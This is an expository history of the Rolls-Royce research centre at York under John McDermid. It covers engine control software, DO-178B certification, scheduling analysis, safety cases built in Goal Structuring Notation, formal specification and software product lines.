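# John McDermid and the Rolls-Royce University Technology Centre for engine control software at York

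## Digital engine control and the founding of the York centre, 1987 to 1996

John McDermid is a British computer scientist who works on the safety of systems that depend on software. He has been Professor of Software Engineering at the University of York since 1987. In 1993 the aero-engine maker Rolls-Royce set up a research centre at York, under McDermid's direction, to study how to build the software that controls aircraft engines and how to show that it is safe. It was one of the company's University Technology Centres (UTCs), university research groups that Rolls-Royce funds over many years. Each UTC studies one subject, and York's was systems and software engineering. McDermid now works mainly on autonomous systems and machine learning, where developers similarly have to convince other people that a complicated program is safe before there is much experience of it in use.

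### What an engine controller does

The computer system that runs a modern jet engine is a Full Authority Digital Engine Controller, or FADEC. "Full authority" means that it controls the engine with no mechanical override. It receives a demand from the pilot's thrust lever and readings of temperature, pressure and shaft speed from sensors. The software compares the engine's actual state with the required one, adjusts the fuel flow to reduce the difference, and then reads the sensors again. Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, describes a controller for a small turbofan whose main loop runs every 25 milliseconds.

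Older engines used hydraulics and mechanical parts for control. Bate's 1998 York doctoral thesis, *Scheduling and Timing Analysis for Safety Critical Real-Time Systems*, describes this hardware as expensive, large, heavy and limited in speed. The hardware also had to be paid for in every engine, whereas a company pays to write a program once.

Software brought its own problems, including timing errors. Many control loops add together three quantities: the present error, its running total and its rate of change. The program estimates the rate of change by subtracting the last reading from the current one and dividing by the time between them, which it assumes is constant. *Establishing timing requirements for control loops in real-time systems* (Bate, McDermid and Nightingale, 2003) works through a case where the true rate is 2. If other tasks on the processor shift one reading by half a period,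 the program gets 1 or 3 instead, a 50 per cent error, even though every formula in the code is correct.

### Random and systematic failures

A FADEC usually has two channels. In Atherton's example these are two identical computers, one in control and one on standby. Each checks its sensor readings for impossible values and compares them with the other computer's readings. If a part breaks, the working channel takes over. This works well against random failures, where a component wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment. Engineers can estimate how often that happens and calculate the odds of losing both channels at once.

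A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy of the program contains the same mistake, so a second channel running the same program does not protect against it.

Atherton recounts a case from ground tests of a new software version. Testers cut and restored the power to both channels, then to only one. That channel restarted in a test mode and stuck there waiting for a result from the other channel, which had restarted in a different mode and never ran the test. The fuel shutoff valve closes only when both channels command it, so it stayed open. The stuck channel sent full current to the fuel metering valve, as its test routine required. The other channel interpreted the slowing of the engine as a sensor fault and switched the ignition on, which the designers had chosen as the safe default. A large flame came out of the back of the engine.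 Nothing had broken, but Atherton counted about seven errors in the requirements, only two of them new in that version. The software had already passed verification at both the FADEC supplier and the engine maker. The company fixed the problem before certification.

Engine makers do not trust software with everything. If a shaft spins too fast, the engine can throw a turbine blade through its casing. According to Atherton, the system that cuts the fuel to prevent this uses analogue electronics and no software.

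### What the regulator asks for

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that an aircraft or engine, including its software, meets the safety rules. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that regulators do not certify the software separately. They start by considering what could happen to the aircraft. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing counts as catastrophic and must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

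Rushby shows where such a figure can come from, using the example of a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or roughly ten million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is around 114,000 years, so nobody can run a program long enough to observe such a rate.

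The civil aviation software standard DO-178B, which dates from 1992 and has since been succeeded by DO-178C, instead sets objectives for developing and checking the software. The number of objectives depends on how bad a failure could be. Level A, the strictest of its five development assurance levels, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. All 66 objectives apply at Level A, compared with 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D, and for some of them the checkers must be independent of the developers. One Level A objective requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements and show that, during those tests, each condition in a decision has by itself changed the outcome. According to Atherton, all aero-engine control software falls under Level A.

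In this scheme, the safety rules are expressed as failure rates, but the objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels just require more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He favours a proposal to treat the evidence as raising the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all, but the standard contains no such argument. The people who wrote it presumably reasoned about why each objective mattered, but they did not write the reasoning down.

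The alternative is a safety case, in which the developer has to argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Much of York's later reputation rests on methods for making such arguments.

### McDermid and the new centre

Before coming to York, McDermid was a research scientist at the Ministry of Defence and then spent five years in the software industry. At York he built up a research group in high integrity systems engineering, and he was working with companies well before Rolls-Royce arrived. In 1992 his group and a spin-out company, York Software Engineering, shared a British Computer Society award for CADiZ, a tool for writing specifications in the mathematical notation Z (University of York, *BCS IT Award 1992*).

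Rolls-Royce, meanwhile, was reorganising its university research. A company survey in about 1989 had found projects scattered over many institutions, some too small to be of much use. Philip Ruffles, later the company's director of engineering and technology, decided to concentrate the money in fewer, larger centres with long-term agreements. *Do the big shots call the shots?* (Patel, 1998) includes a table of the sixteen centres that resulted. The York centre opened in October 1993.

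York is the only one of the sixteen centres in the table where Rolls-Royce's research funding began in the same year as the centre, 1993. At the other fifteen, the company had been funding research for at least two years before the centre opened, and at several for more than twenty. Rolls-Royce therefore seems to have gone to York for something it had not been buying from universities on any scale, though neither the company nor the university has published its reasons.

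The founding agreement, budget, formal statement of aims and staff list are also not public. For comparison, the Cambridge centre for nickel alloys opened in 1994 with £1.25 million over five years. York may well have cost less because it needed no furnaces or test rigs, but that is a guess.

The publications of the centre's members are the best evidence of its purpose. *Towards a fixed priority scheduler for an aircraft application* (Bate, Burns and colleagues, 1996) presents their work there as process improvement for safety-critical systems under DO-178B. In other words, Rolls-Royce wanted better ways of producing software that it already knew how to certify. *Technology Transfer* (Bate, Burns and colleagues, 1996) lists twelve authors, including McDermid, though probably not all of them belonged to the centre. McDermid's biography in the 2003 paper on control loops names him as the centre's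 director.

### How the research worked

Every UTC had roughly the same structure. According to a company description carried by The Auto Channel (2000), each had a senior academic as director, a co-ordinator from Rolls-Royce, and a core team of research staff and students on a rolling five-year programme. A Rolls-Royce business unit "owned" each centre. According to NCUB's *Rolls-Royce University Technology Centre network*, the university usually took an idea as far as a laboratory demonstration, and the company then paid for the expensive testing. John Kelly, the company's head of university liaison, told Patel that centres began with medium-term problems and took on both shorter- and longer-term ones as they matured.

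Iain Bate joined the York centre in 1994, after four years at British Aerospace, to turn a piece of scheduling theory into something Rolls-Royce could use. An engine controller runs dozens of small tasks on one processor. Engineers normally fixed the order of these tasks in advance in a repeating timetable, fitting each one into whatever gap would hold it. The processors were often nearly full, so a small change to the software could force an expensive rework of the timetable, and programmers split tasks in unnatural places to make them fit.

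Under fixed priority scheduling, each task has a rank instead of a time slot, and the highest-ranked task that is ready runs next. The engineer has to prove that every task finishes on time. For each task, the engineer adds up its longest running time, the longest it can wait for a lower-ranked task to finish, and the longest that higher-ranked tasks can delay it. If the total is below the deadline, the task will finish on time even in the worst case.

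The theory already existed when Bate started, so most of the work went into problems it did not cover, such as overruns, the scheduler's own running time, and the form of evidence a certifier would accept. By 1998 Bate could report that the Joint Aviation Authorities, then the European certification body, had approved the method and that Rolls-Royce had used it on an actual engine controller.

### British Aerospace and Sheffield

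York already had a similar centre, the Dependable Computing Systems Centre, which British Aerospace, York and the University of Newcastle had founded in 1991. McDermid came to direct that too. According to the University of York's *DSCS* page, its three themes were requirements and specification, real-time systems, and safety engineering, again with both strategic and tactical work and case studies from real projects. It differed mainly in having a second university and a wider set of customers, which later included the missile maker MBDA.

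The subjects overlapped heavily with those of the Rolls-Royce centre, and so did the people. Bate, for example, moved from one centre to the other in 1999. Credit is therefore hard to assign, because an author's name does not show which centre, if either, produced a York paper on aircraft software from the 1990s.

Rolls-Royce's centre in control and systems engineering at Sheffield opened in the same month as York's, but the company had been funding research there since 1986. Broadly, Sheffield worked on what the controller should do, and York on how to build the software and show that it was safe. Sheffield's best-known result is a control law for fuel flow, developed from 2002. Rolls-Royce had traditionally used a simple law whose settings changed with flight conditions, and engineers had to tune and verify it across all of them. The new law inverts a model of how shaft speed responds to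 fuel, so that it can calculate the fuel needed for a desired response. This cut the number of tuning parameters from 55 to 5, and the law went into the Trent 1000 engine for the Boeing 787, according to the University of Sheffield's *A new design methodology for civil aero-engine control*. Having fewer parameters also reduced the cost of verifying the software, which was the side of the problem York worked on.

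### The 1996 prize

In November 1996 York won a Queen's Anniversary Prize for its computer science, particularly for technology transfer to industry. According to the university's announcement, *University wins Queen's Award* (1996), the department was then attracting about 20 per cent of all industrially sponsored computing research in British universities. The announcement does not mention McDermid or either centre, and its examples include nuclear plant, medical implants and railways as well as aircraft.

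The link between the award and the two centres comes from McDermid's biography in the 2003 paper, which describes their combined work as "a significant factor" in the award. Authors usually supply such notes themselves. The claim is plausible, given what the prize was for, but it covers both centres and doesn't separate Rolls-Royce's share from British Aerospace's.

### Was it a good bargain?

The researchers were attracted mainly by access to a real engine controller. A university group cannot build one, and without it they would have had to test their scheduling methods on invented examples. The company gained a supply of people who knew its products. Sheffield reports that well over twenty of its engineers went on to Rolls-Royce or its controls business. York has no comparable published figure, and not all of its researchers joined the company. Two of the colleagues whom Bate thanks had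 already left for a software consultancy and a Swiss bank.

Kelly, Wiseall and Knott (2002), in *Effective technology transfer in Rolls-Royce*, call the UTCs one of the more effective forms of collaboration between industry and universities. They add that assessments often identify technology transfer, or getting results into use, as one of the most critical issues.

Confidentiality made the research harder to verify. Sheffield wrote its account of the new control law for a national assessment of research, which was meant to demonstrate results to outsiders. The published version has the phrase "text removed for publication" in five places, once in place of the entire opening of the passage on skilled people. Two of Sheffield's supporting documents are confidential company papers. The fall from 55 parameters to 5 is probably right, but readers outside Rolls-Royce have to take it on trust.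 York did publish a good deal, including Bate's thesis, which has a case study of a real controller. Still, secrecy arguably does more harm in York's field than in Sheffield's, because a control law can be judged by whether it works on the engine, while a safety argument improves when sceptical people can read it and look for holes.

Because British Aerospace also paid, McDermid depended less on one company's budget than most UTC directors did, but British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce both built aircraft systems and faced much the same regulators. A firm that has to meet DO-178B has an obvious reason to pay for research into cheaper ways of meeting it, and rather less reason to pay for research into whether meeting it makes engines safer.

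## A safety argument made before the design, late 1990s

Rolls-Royce did pay for at least one attempt to write down why an engine controller developed under DO-178B should count as safe. Kelly, Bate and colleagues, in *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, set out such an argument for a new type of controller before anyone had designed it in detail. Its four authors, Tim Kelly, Iain Bate, John McDermid and Alan Burns, all give the Rolls-Royce centre as their address and thank the company for its money, so this is clearly the centre's own work. York's publication list places the paper at a 1997 workshop in Sydney. (Tim Kelly was a York researcher, not the John Kelly who ran Rolls-Royce's university liaison.)

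### The trouble with leaving it to the end

Companies often wrote the safety case last, after building and testing the system, because they saw certification as a final hurdle. If they then found a flaw in the argument, they might have to redesign the system or redo much of the analysis. Kelly and colleagues cite a plant at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, where a late safety case had caused this kind of trouble. Starting late also meant that engineers had to remember why they had made each safety decision.

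The remedy, which Ministry of Defence standards were beginning to require, was to issue the safety case in stages. One standard called for a preliminary version after the requirements, an interim one after the first design work, and an operational one just before the system entered service. Engineers writing the preliminary version have listed the hazards and estimated the risks, but they have no detailed design to test, so they cannot yet show that the system is safe. They can write down the claims they expect to make and the evidence they expect to produce, so that the customer or regulator can object while changes are still cheap.

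Kelly and colleagues promise a largely commercial benefit. They want to reduce "certification risk", which in practice means the risk of expensive rework before a regulator will accept the product. They also expect engineers who know the safety objectives early to design to meet them, but they do not claim that the method reduces accidents.

### Goals, strategies and solutions

Most safety cases at the time were long prose documents. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid described having to annotate and cross-reference industrial examples to find the argument, though the examples often contained a convincing one.

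Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram instead. A goal is a claim, such as that the system can tolerate the failure of any single component. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, perhaps by taking each hazard in turn. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a fault tree, which maps the combinations of faults that could cause a hazard. Context boxes hold the information needed to interpret a goal, such as a definition. Other symbols mark assumptions, justifications, and goals that still need work. A preliminary safety case has many of these unfinished goals, because most of its branches cannot yet end in evidence.

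The notation originated outside the Rolls-Royce centre. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a statement prepared for a national research assessment, traces it to two publicly funded projects on a software tool, the Safety Argument Manager. The researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of practical arguments directly to safety cases. But industrial users wanted a notation that showed an argument at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a requirements engineering technique that breaks large goals into smaller ones. McDermid published an early version in 1994. Tim Kelly, who came to York as a research student that year, then defined the symbols precisely and wrote a step-by-step method, which became his doctoral thesis.

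Rolls-Royce was one of five industrial partners on the second project and an early user. The university describes the results of that use as promising but inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge related work in the Rolls-Royce centre. The centre therefore deserves some of the credit, but the main project was public. GSN later spread beyond engines, and by 2013 the tool maker Adelard was reporting that 75 per cent of British military aircraft had a safety case based on it.

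### The proposed controller

A conventional engine controller used a central processor with a separate cable to every sensor and actuator. The York group proposed dividing the work among several subsystems, connected to "smart" sensors and actuators through a shared databus. This could save weight and money, and engineers could add another subsystem if they needed more computing power. But regulators examine anything new especially closely, so the group wanted to know from the start how it would argue that the design was safe.

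Each subsystem has three processors doing the same job, each with its own memory and clock. A voter compares their outputs. If one processor disagrees with the other two, the voter resets it, and if it needs several resets in quick succession, the voter stops using it. A countdown timer, the timing watchdog, catches any processor that overruns. The design has two databuses, because the cable for a third would have weighed too much. Tasks are scheduled by fixed priority, and a task that has started always finishes before another begins.

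Recovery has to be quick because the effect of an error depends on how long it lasts. A brief error in the fuel demand is unlikely to overheat an engine, because the metal takes time to heat up, but a permanent one could. Even a momentary wrong command can be catastrophic if it deploys a thrust reverser in flight, and Kelly and colleagues point to the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767.

### A budget of one failure in a million hours

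The top goal is that the architecture provides an acceptably safe platform for engine control. According to a note beside it, the customer decides what is acceptable. Below this goal, the argument splits into a quantitative branch, about how often the platform fails, and a qualitative branch, about whether it has the properties it needs.

The quantitative branch starts from a rate of about 1 × 10⁻⁵ aircraft losses per flight hour due to engine failures. Kelly and colleagues assign a tenth of this, 1 × 10⁻⁶, to the engine control system. They count any missing, unwanted, wrong or badly timed control output as a failure.

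York's budget is much looser than the usual target for catastrophic failure of a single avionics function, which Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, gives as 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is partly because York's budget covers a whole control system, while the stricter target covers one function or failure condition. But scope cannot fully explain the difference. In Rushby's example of an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the combined target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of York's budget for engine control alone.

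Severity presumably explains the remaining difference. Many controller failures would disable one engine, and an airliner can land without it. If only one controller failure in a thousand led to disaster, a rate of 10⁻⁶ would meet the 10⁻⁹ target. But Kelly and colleagues do not make this argument, and the top event in their planned fault tree is "catastrophic failure".

The 10⁻⁵ figure is harder to explain. Bishop puts civil jet flying at about 50 million hours a year worldwide, with around 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. At one loss per 100,000 hours, engine failures alone would destroy 500 aircraft a year. Perhaps the figure refers to loss of an engine's thrust, or to military aircraft. Either way, both figures are probably best read as placeholders in an example of how to build an argument.

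Random failures are the easier part of this branch. Engineers set a reliability target for each component, check it by listing the ways the component can fail, and combine the results in the fault tree. As an illustration, suppose that each of the three processors fails independently with probability p = 0.0001 in a given hour. The chance that at least two fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.00000003

or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Three fairly ordinary processors would make a subsystem about thirty times better than the budget for the whole controller, before counting the voter, the databuses and the other subsystems.

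The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently, but a mistake in a program that all three run gets past the voter just as it gets past a second channel. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, use past accidents and incidents to show that the danger is real. Having separate teams write different programs helps less than one might hope, partly because every team works from the same requirements, including any mistakes in them. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recall a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected.

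Kelly and colleagues use a different kind of evidence for systematic failures. They support the goal that systematic errors contribute little enough to the risk with a second goal, that the engineers used tools and methods suited to the severity of the possible failures. They support the second goal with development to Level A. But a context box in the same diagram defines "sufficient" as meeting the target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Read literally, the diagram uses a development process as evidence for a failure rate.

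A looser reading may be possible. Rushby (2015) complains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that GSN does not define exactly what its context boxes mean, and this seems a good example of why that matters.

### Timing, resources and recovery

The qualitative branch contains no failure rates. The timing part covers whether the timing requirements are correct and whether the controller meets them. Most of the requirements came from existing control loops, and Kelly and colleagues report that similar engines had operated safely with a common set of requirements for more than ten million hours. They planned to check that the requirements still suited the new design, first in simulation and then in engine trials. To show that the controller meets its deadlines, they rely on the mathematical analysis that fixed priority scheduling allows.

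The part on resources covers processor time, memory and databus capacity. Engineers find these hard to predict, and a bad guess often leads to rework. The group's answer was to make the architecture easy to extend, and to show later that even worst-case use stays within limits.

For fault recovery, the voter has to detect wrong values and the watchdog has to detect late ones, both within a fixed time. The controller then restarts the faulty processor or stops using it. Kelly and colleagues assume at most two processor faults and one databus fault in a flight. If both processor faults were in the same subsystem, much would depend on restarts working, because once the voter has discarded one processor, it can detect that the remaining two disagree but not which of them is right.

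This branch covers only how the platform behaves when something fails, because the group was designing a platform and had no details of the engine-control program. A controller could therefore satisfy every goal here and still calculate the wrong fuel flow.

### What testing could show

To demonstrate a failure rate below one per million hours by testing alone, without regard to the process, Rolls-Royce would have needed about 340 years of failure-free running. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough that software failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. This requires λT to be about 3, so T is about 3 million hours.

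A hundred test rigs would cut the 340 years to less than three and a half. But Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, says such calculations require that the inputs in service have the same distribution as those in the test, that the testers notice every dangerous failure, and that nobody change the software. A single correction can therefore force the engineers to restart the test.

Daniels and Tudor object to the method. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run without failing for 35,040 hours, to the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Just before that failure, the formula above would give 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in about 11,700 hours. Thomas thinks it is reasonable to treat software failures as random, because a program's inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. Daniels and Tudor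 think this is usually a mistake. On either view, testing alone cannot establish the failure rates needed in aviation.

The same conditions limit what the ten million hours on similar engines can show. If those hours had been failure-free and had come from identical software in identical use, they would support a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within York's budget. But they came from other controllers, and Kelly and colleagues use only those controllers' timing requirements in their argument.

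### Does Level A show reliability?

The whole claim about systematic error therefore rests on Level A, which is the weakest step in the argument. This step runs into the conundrum Rushby described. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's explicit statement that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

Critics of process-based standards go further. In *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Ladkin argues that nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and product quality. His example is the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how well an organisation manages development, so his argument does not apply directly to DO-178B. He also reports a 2004 discussion in which he, McDermid and two others agreed that good practice left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. At that rate, a 50,000-line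 program could still contain dozens of defects, although many might be harmless. Bishop also finds very little empirical evidence that complying with a safety standard produces a tolerable rate of dangerous failures.

McDermid came to share some of these doubts. In a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, he asked whether risk varies with the levels in the standards, and considered arguing from evidence about the product instead. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly also observed that developers relied mainly on standards to show that software was fit for use. Two of the four people who had based a safety argument on Level A were therefore soon looking for a better basis for one.

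The reply comes from aviation's service record. Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. They write that in that time investigators have not attributed any hull loss in passenger service to software developed under these standards failing to implement its requirements correctly. Bishop makes the same point with a calculation. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems, each failing at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, about the best that testing can usually demonstrate, there would be around 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Real avionics must therefore be far more reliable than testing could have shown.

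This is good evidence that civil aviation as a whole produces safe enough software, but weaker evidence for the step in York's argument. No comparable fleet flies with critical software developed another way, so the record does not show how much of the safety comes from the standard and how much from cautious design, backup systems, pilots and the correction of faults after incidents.

The record also excludes mistakes in the requirements, which Daniels and Tudor themselves call the weak link. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. York's goal covers all systematic errors, and the engine-test fire that Atherton described began with a mistake in the requirements.

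Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn the approach that Rushby favours into a formula linking process to failure rate. If assurance work justifies a probability q that the software has no relevant faults, and faulty software would fail on any one flight with probability f, the chance of surviving n flights is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows, but the second does, so certifiers also need some failure-free experience. Flight tests might justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, and those six months would then help to justify the next.

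The idea could meet York's budget. Suppose, as an illustration, that testing has limited f to 10⁻⁴ per hour and that Level A justifies 99 per cent confidence that there are no faults. The chance of failure in an hour is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is the 10⁻⁶ that York needed. Reaching 10⁻⁹ in the same way would take 99.999 per cent confidence. But nobody knows how much confidence Level A justifies. Rushby and colleagues proposed to find out by asking certifiers and by looking at how many systems had never failed in use, though they admit that both approaches have weaknesses.

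### Whether arguing early helped

Kelly and colleagues concluded that developing the safety argument alongside the architecture had made safety part of the design and increased their confidence that they could eventually make a case for certification. However, their work was a design exercise on a simplified controller. They had no comparison with a team that left its safety case to the end, and no results from an engine in service.

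A later project did use the approach, when Westland Helicopters replaced a helicopter's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. In *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction*, Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly compared the expected merits of GSN with their experience of building the preliminary safety case. Chinneck, Pumfrey and McDermid followed up with *The HEAT/ACT Preliminary Safety Case* (2004), which considered whether the effort had been worthwhile. Both papers are appraisals by people involved in the work, and again neither had a comparison group.

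In *Safety Cases* (2021), the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the evidence for safety cases in general and called it poor. They found almost no research on whether companies would do more good by spending the same money on other safety work. They still thought there were good reasons to expect safety cases to help. Few companies publish their safety cases, and researchers often cannot share the data needed for a proper comparison.

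## Formal specification and the cost of certified software, 2000s to 2025

The preliminary safety case covered the computing platform but not the engine-control program. In the 2000s McDermid and three York colleagues, Andy Galloway, Frantz Iwu and Ian Toyn, worked on the program's specification and on finding mistakes in it before anyone wrote code. They called their method Practical Formal Specification (PFS).

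Formal methods use mathematics to specify what a program should do and to prove properties of it. In the classical approach, refinement, engineers start from an abstract specification and turn it into code in small steps, proving that each step preserves the meaning. Some safety standards called for formal development, but when Galloway, Iwu and colleagues wrote *On the Formal Development of Safety-Critical Software* (2008), they knew of very few projects that had used refinement, and they set out to explain the technical reasons.

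### Thrust and its stand-ins

A pilot wants thrust, but a controller cannot practically manage thrust directly, so the software controls a surrogate, such as shaft speed or the ratio of two pressures in the engine. If the engineers have misjudged how shaft speed relates to thrust, the program could hold the shaft at exactly the specified speed and the aircraft would still have the wrong thrust. A proof that the code matches its specification would not reveal the mistake.

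Galloway and colleagues started from a model by the software engineer David Parnas, who distinguished four kinds of variable:

- Monitored variables are the real-world quantities that the system responds to, such as the thrust demand, air temperatures and pressures, and shaft speeds.
- Controlled variables are the real-world quantities that it tries to influence. Here that means thrust.
- Input variables are the values that the computer sees, such as the number coming out of an analogue-to-digital converter.
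- Output variables are the values that the computer produces, such as the number that ends up as a current driving a valve.

The requirements for the whole system, which Parnas called REQ, relate monitored variables to controlled ones. The software specification, SOFTREQ, relates inputs to outputs. Two further relations, IN and OUT, describe the sensors and the actuators. The chain

IN → SOFTREQ → OUT

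must then satisfy REQ. In other words, the sensors, software and actuators together have to produce the behaviour that the real world requires. Proving the code correct covers only the middle link.

The York group thought this was still too coarse for an engine, because it put the whole engine between the fuel valve and the thrust. They added variables for the quantities the controller directly senses and changes. In thrust control, it changes fuel flow. Another set of variables describes the electrical signals entering and leaving the controller. Engineers can then state separate requirements for thrust, fuel flow and the signals, and check that they agree. The group conceded that the relation between fuel flow and thrust would often be too complicated to write out as a sensor's can be, so they asked only that the requirements be consistent with a model of the physical world.

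They also divided up the software. In a highly critical system such as flight control, the code that checks and chooses between redundant sensors, processors and actuators can make up 80 per cent or more of the program. Classical refinement is poorly suited to this code. The controller should meet its requirements in normal conditions and after some sensor failures, but it cannot when it has too little good data. Whether it has enough depends on the world outside the program, so engineers cannot easily express this condition in terms of the program's own variables.

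### How PFS works

Galloway and colleagues added mathematics only where they thought it had engineering value, and they added it to diagrams that control engineers already drew in two common design tools, Simulink and Stateflow. Simulink diagrams show signals passing through calculations, and Stateflow diagrams show states, such as "starting" and "running", and the conditions for moving between them. They did not try to put the whole problem into one formal notation, because they would have needed to formalise the atmosphere, the fuel and the sensors, and control theory does not fit into methods designed for discrete programs.

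The first step is to restrict the notation, because the tools amount to a graphical programming language in which engineers can write very poor specifications.

Next, the engineer writes assumptions about the physical system onto the diagram, such as the maximum rate at which a temperature can change. Suppose a temperature cannot change by more than 200 degrees a second. If the software reads it every 25 milliseconds, two successive readings can differ by at most 5 degrees, and a jump of 50 degrees points to a faulty sensor. If the software reads it every 50 milliseconds, it must allow a difference of up to 10 degrees.

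Some assumptions concern intermediate values in the diagram, so PFS works backwards to find what they imply about the engine. If a calculation doubles its input, and the engineer has assumed that the result changes by at most 10 units per cycle, then the input must change by at most 5. People who know the engine have to judge whether that is true, because the formal analysis cannot determine it.

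A tool called the Simulink/Stateflow Analyser then translates the diagram and its assumptions into logic and generates a list of checks. These include checks that the transitions cover every possible situation, that no two transitions apply at once, and that the specification is consistent with the assumptions. For example, if a controller moves from "cold" to "warm" above 500 degrees and stays in "cold" below 500, the specification does not cover exactly 500. If the conditions were instead "500 or above" and "500 or below", both rules would apply at exactly 500.

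The assumptions reduce the number of cases the engineer has to specify. If "hot" begins at 600 degrees and the temperature can change by only 5 degrees between readings, it cannot go straight from "cold" to "hot", so the diagram needs no such transition. A wrong assumption is dangerous because the controller would have no specified response to the jump.

Finally, the tool tries to show that the checks hold, using automated proof and model checking, which searches a system's possible states. Two members of the group had written about proving such properties with CADiZ, the York tool that shared the 1992 award. Other researchers had developed ClawZ, a method for proving that code matches a Simulink diagram. Galloway and colleagues saw ClawZ and PFS as complementary, because PFS is meant to find faults in the diagram itself.

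### The engine study and its limits

Iwu, Galloway and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Safety and Formal Analyses using UML and PFS*, applied the method to the function that selects reverse thrust on a turbojet. This was a sensible choice because a thrust reverser deploying in flight can be dangerous. They modelled the function in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard family of software design diagrams, and combined PFS with various safety analyses. They argued that engineers benefit significantly from formally validating a design as well as doing the safety analysis needed for certification. The study showed how the techniques could fit together on one function, but it is only weak evidence of how many mistakes PFS would catch, or how much time it would save, on a whole controller.

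The group admitted that PFS left some of the hardest problems unsolved. It could not show that a control loop was stable, meaning that it would settle instead of oscillating, because that would have required adding timing to the formal model. PFS largely left out timing and numerical accuracy, so it would probably miss the kind of timing error that Bate, McDermid and Nightingale had described in 2003.

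Galloway and colleagues also thought their rules were probably too strict, which made it awkward to relax a requirement after the loss of a sensor. This seems a serious limitation because so much of a critical program deals with such losses.

The Ministry of Defence supported the PFS project, and a public research council, the EPSRC, supported some of the more detailed work behind it. Galloway and colleagues thank Rolls-Royce, Airbus, BAE Systems and QinetiQ as industrial collaborators. They do not mention the Rolls-Royce centre, so PFS is best counted as part of York's wider work with the aerospace industry.

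### Reusing software across engines

Engine makers also spend money writing and checking similar software for each new engine. Stuart Hutchesson, a Rolls-Royce engineer, studied this problem in a part-time York doctorate supervised by McDermid. *Trusted Product Lines* (Hutchesson, 2013) describes how to build one set of components for a family of engines and generate each engine's program from it.

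One example in the thesis is the component that decides whether to fire neither igniter, one or both. Every engine needs logic for automatic and manual starts. Three other features are optional: relighting after a flameout, relighting after the pilot has shut the engine down by mistake, and protection when a lot of water passes through the engine. A project can choose any combination of these, so there are eight possible versions.

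Under Hutchesson's method, the component contains the code for every option, with the optional parts marked, so reviewers can see all the options together. A "decision contract" in the component lists the choices engineers must make for each project. Once they have made them, a tool removes the code for the options they did not select, leaving only the code the engine needs. The tool generates this source code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language designed for automatic analysis.

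Rolls-Royce used the method from 2009 on control software for large civil engines, and flight tests of the first application began in early 2012. Hutchesson analysed 142,000 hours of work that 184 people booked over about two years. The 72 components with options took an average of 527 hours each, 2.6 times the 206-hour average for the 140 without options. If reuse took no extra work, a component with options would save time by the third engine, because writing three separate versions would take about 619 hours. This agrees with the usual rule of thumb for such product families.

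It is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from the options. The components with options also contained about twice as much code, which Hutchesson suspects was partly because the company had chosen larger functions to share. On the other hand, testing had barely begun, accounting for 17 per cent of the hours analysed when it typically reaches half by the end of a project. The data also came from a single product, so the savings on later engines were still a forecast. Hutchesson argues that the project's size and its use of two parallel teams compensate for this. That seems fair for the cost of writing the components, but data from a first product cannot show how much the third will save. Hutchesson had also led the team that designed the architecture, so the evaluation was not independent.

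A bigger problem was that the company's internal auditors wanted evidence that a review of a general component still counted under DO-178B after a tool had turned it into code for a particular engine. The project could not satisfy them, so its engineers reviewed the components again. This weakens the economic case, because if adapting and re-reviewing a component for each later engine cost half as much as writing a new one, the payback would come at the fifth engine instead of the third.

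DO-178B requires a code generator to be developed to the same level as the code it produces, unless its output is checked separately. This is expensive, and almost impossible for a tool that already exists. Hutchesson suggested running automatic checks on the generated code instead. In one example, two relight options set the same variable. Each works when chosen alone, but when a project chooses both, the second assignment overwrites the first and one of the features stops working. SPARK's analyser reports the first assignment as ineffective.

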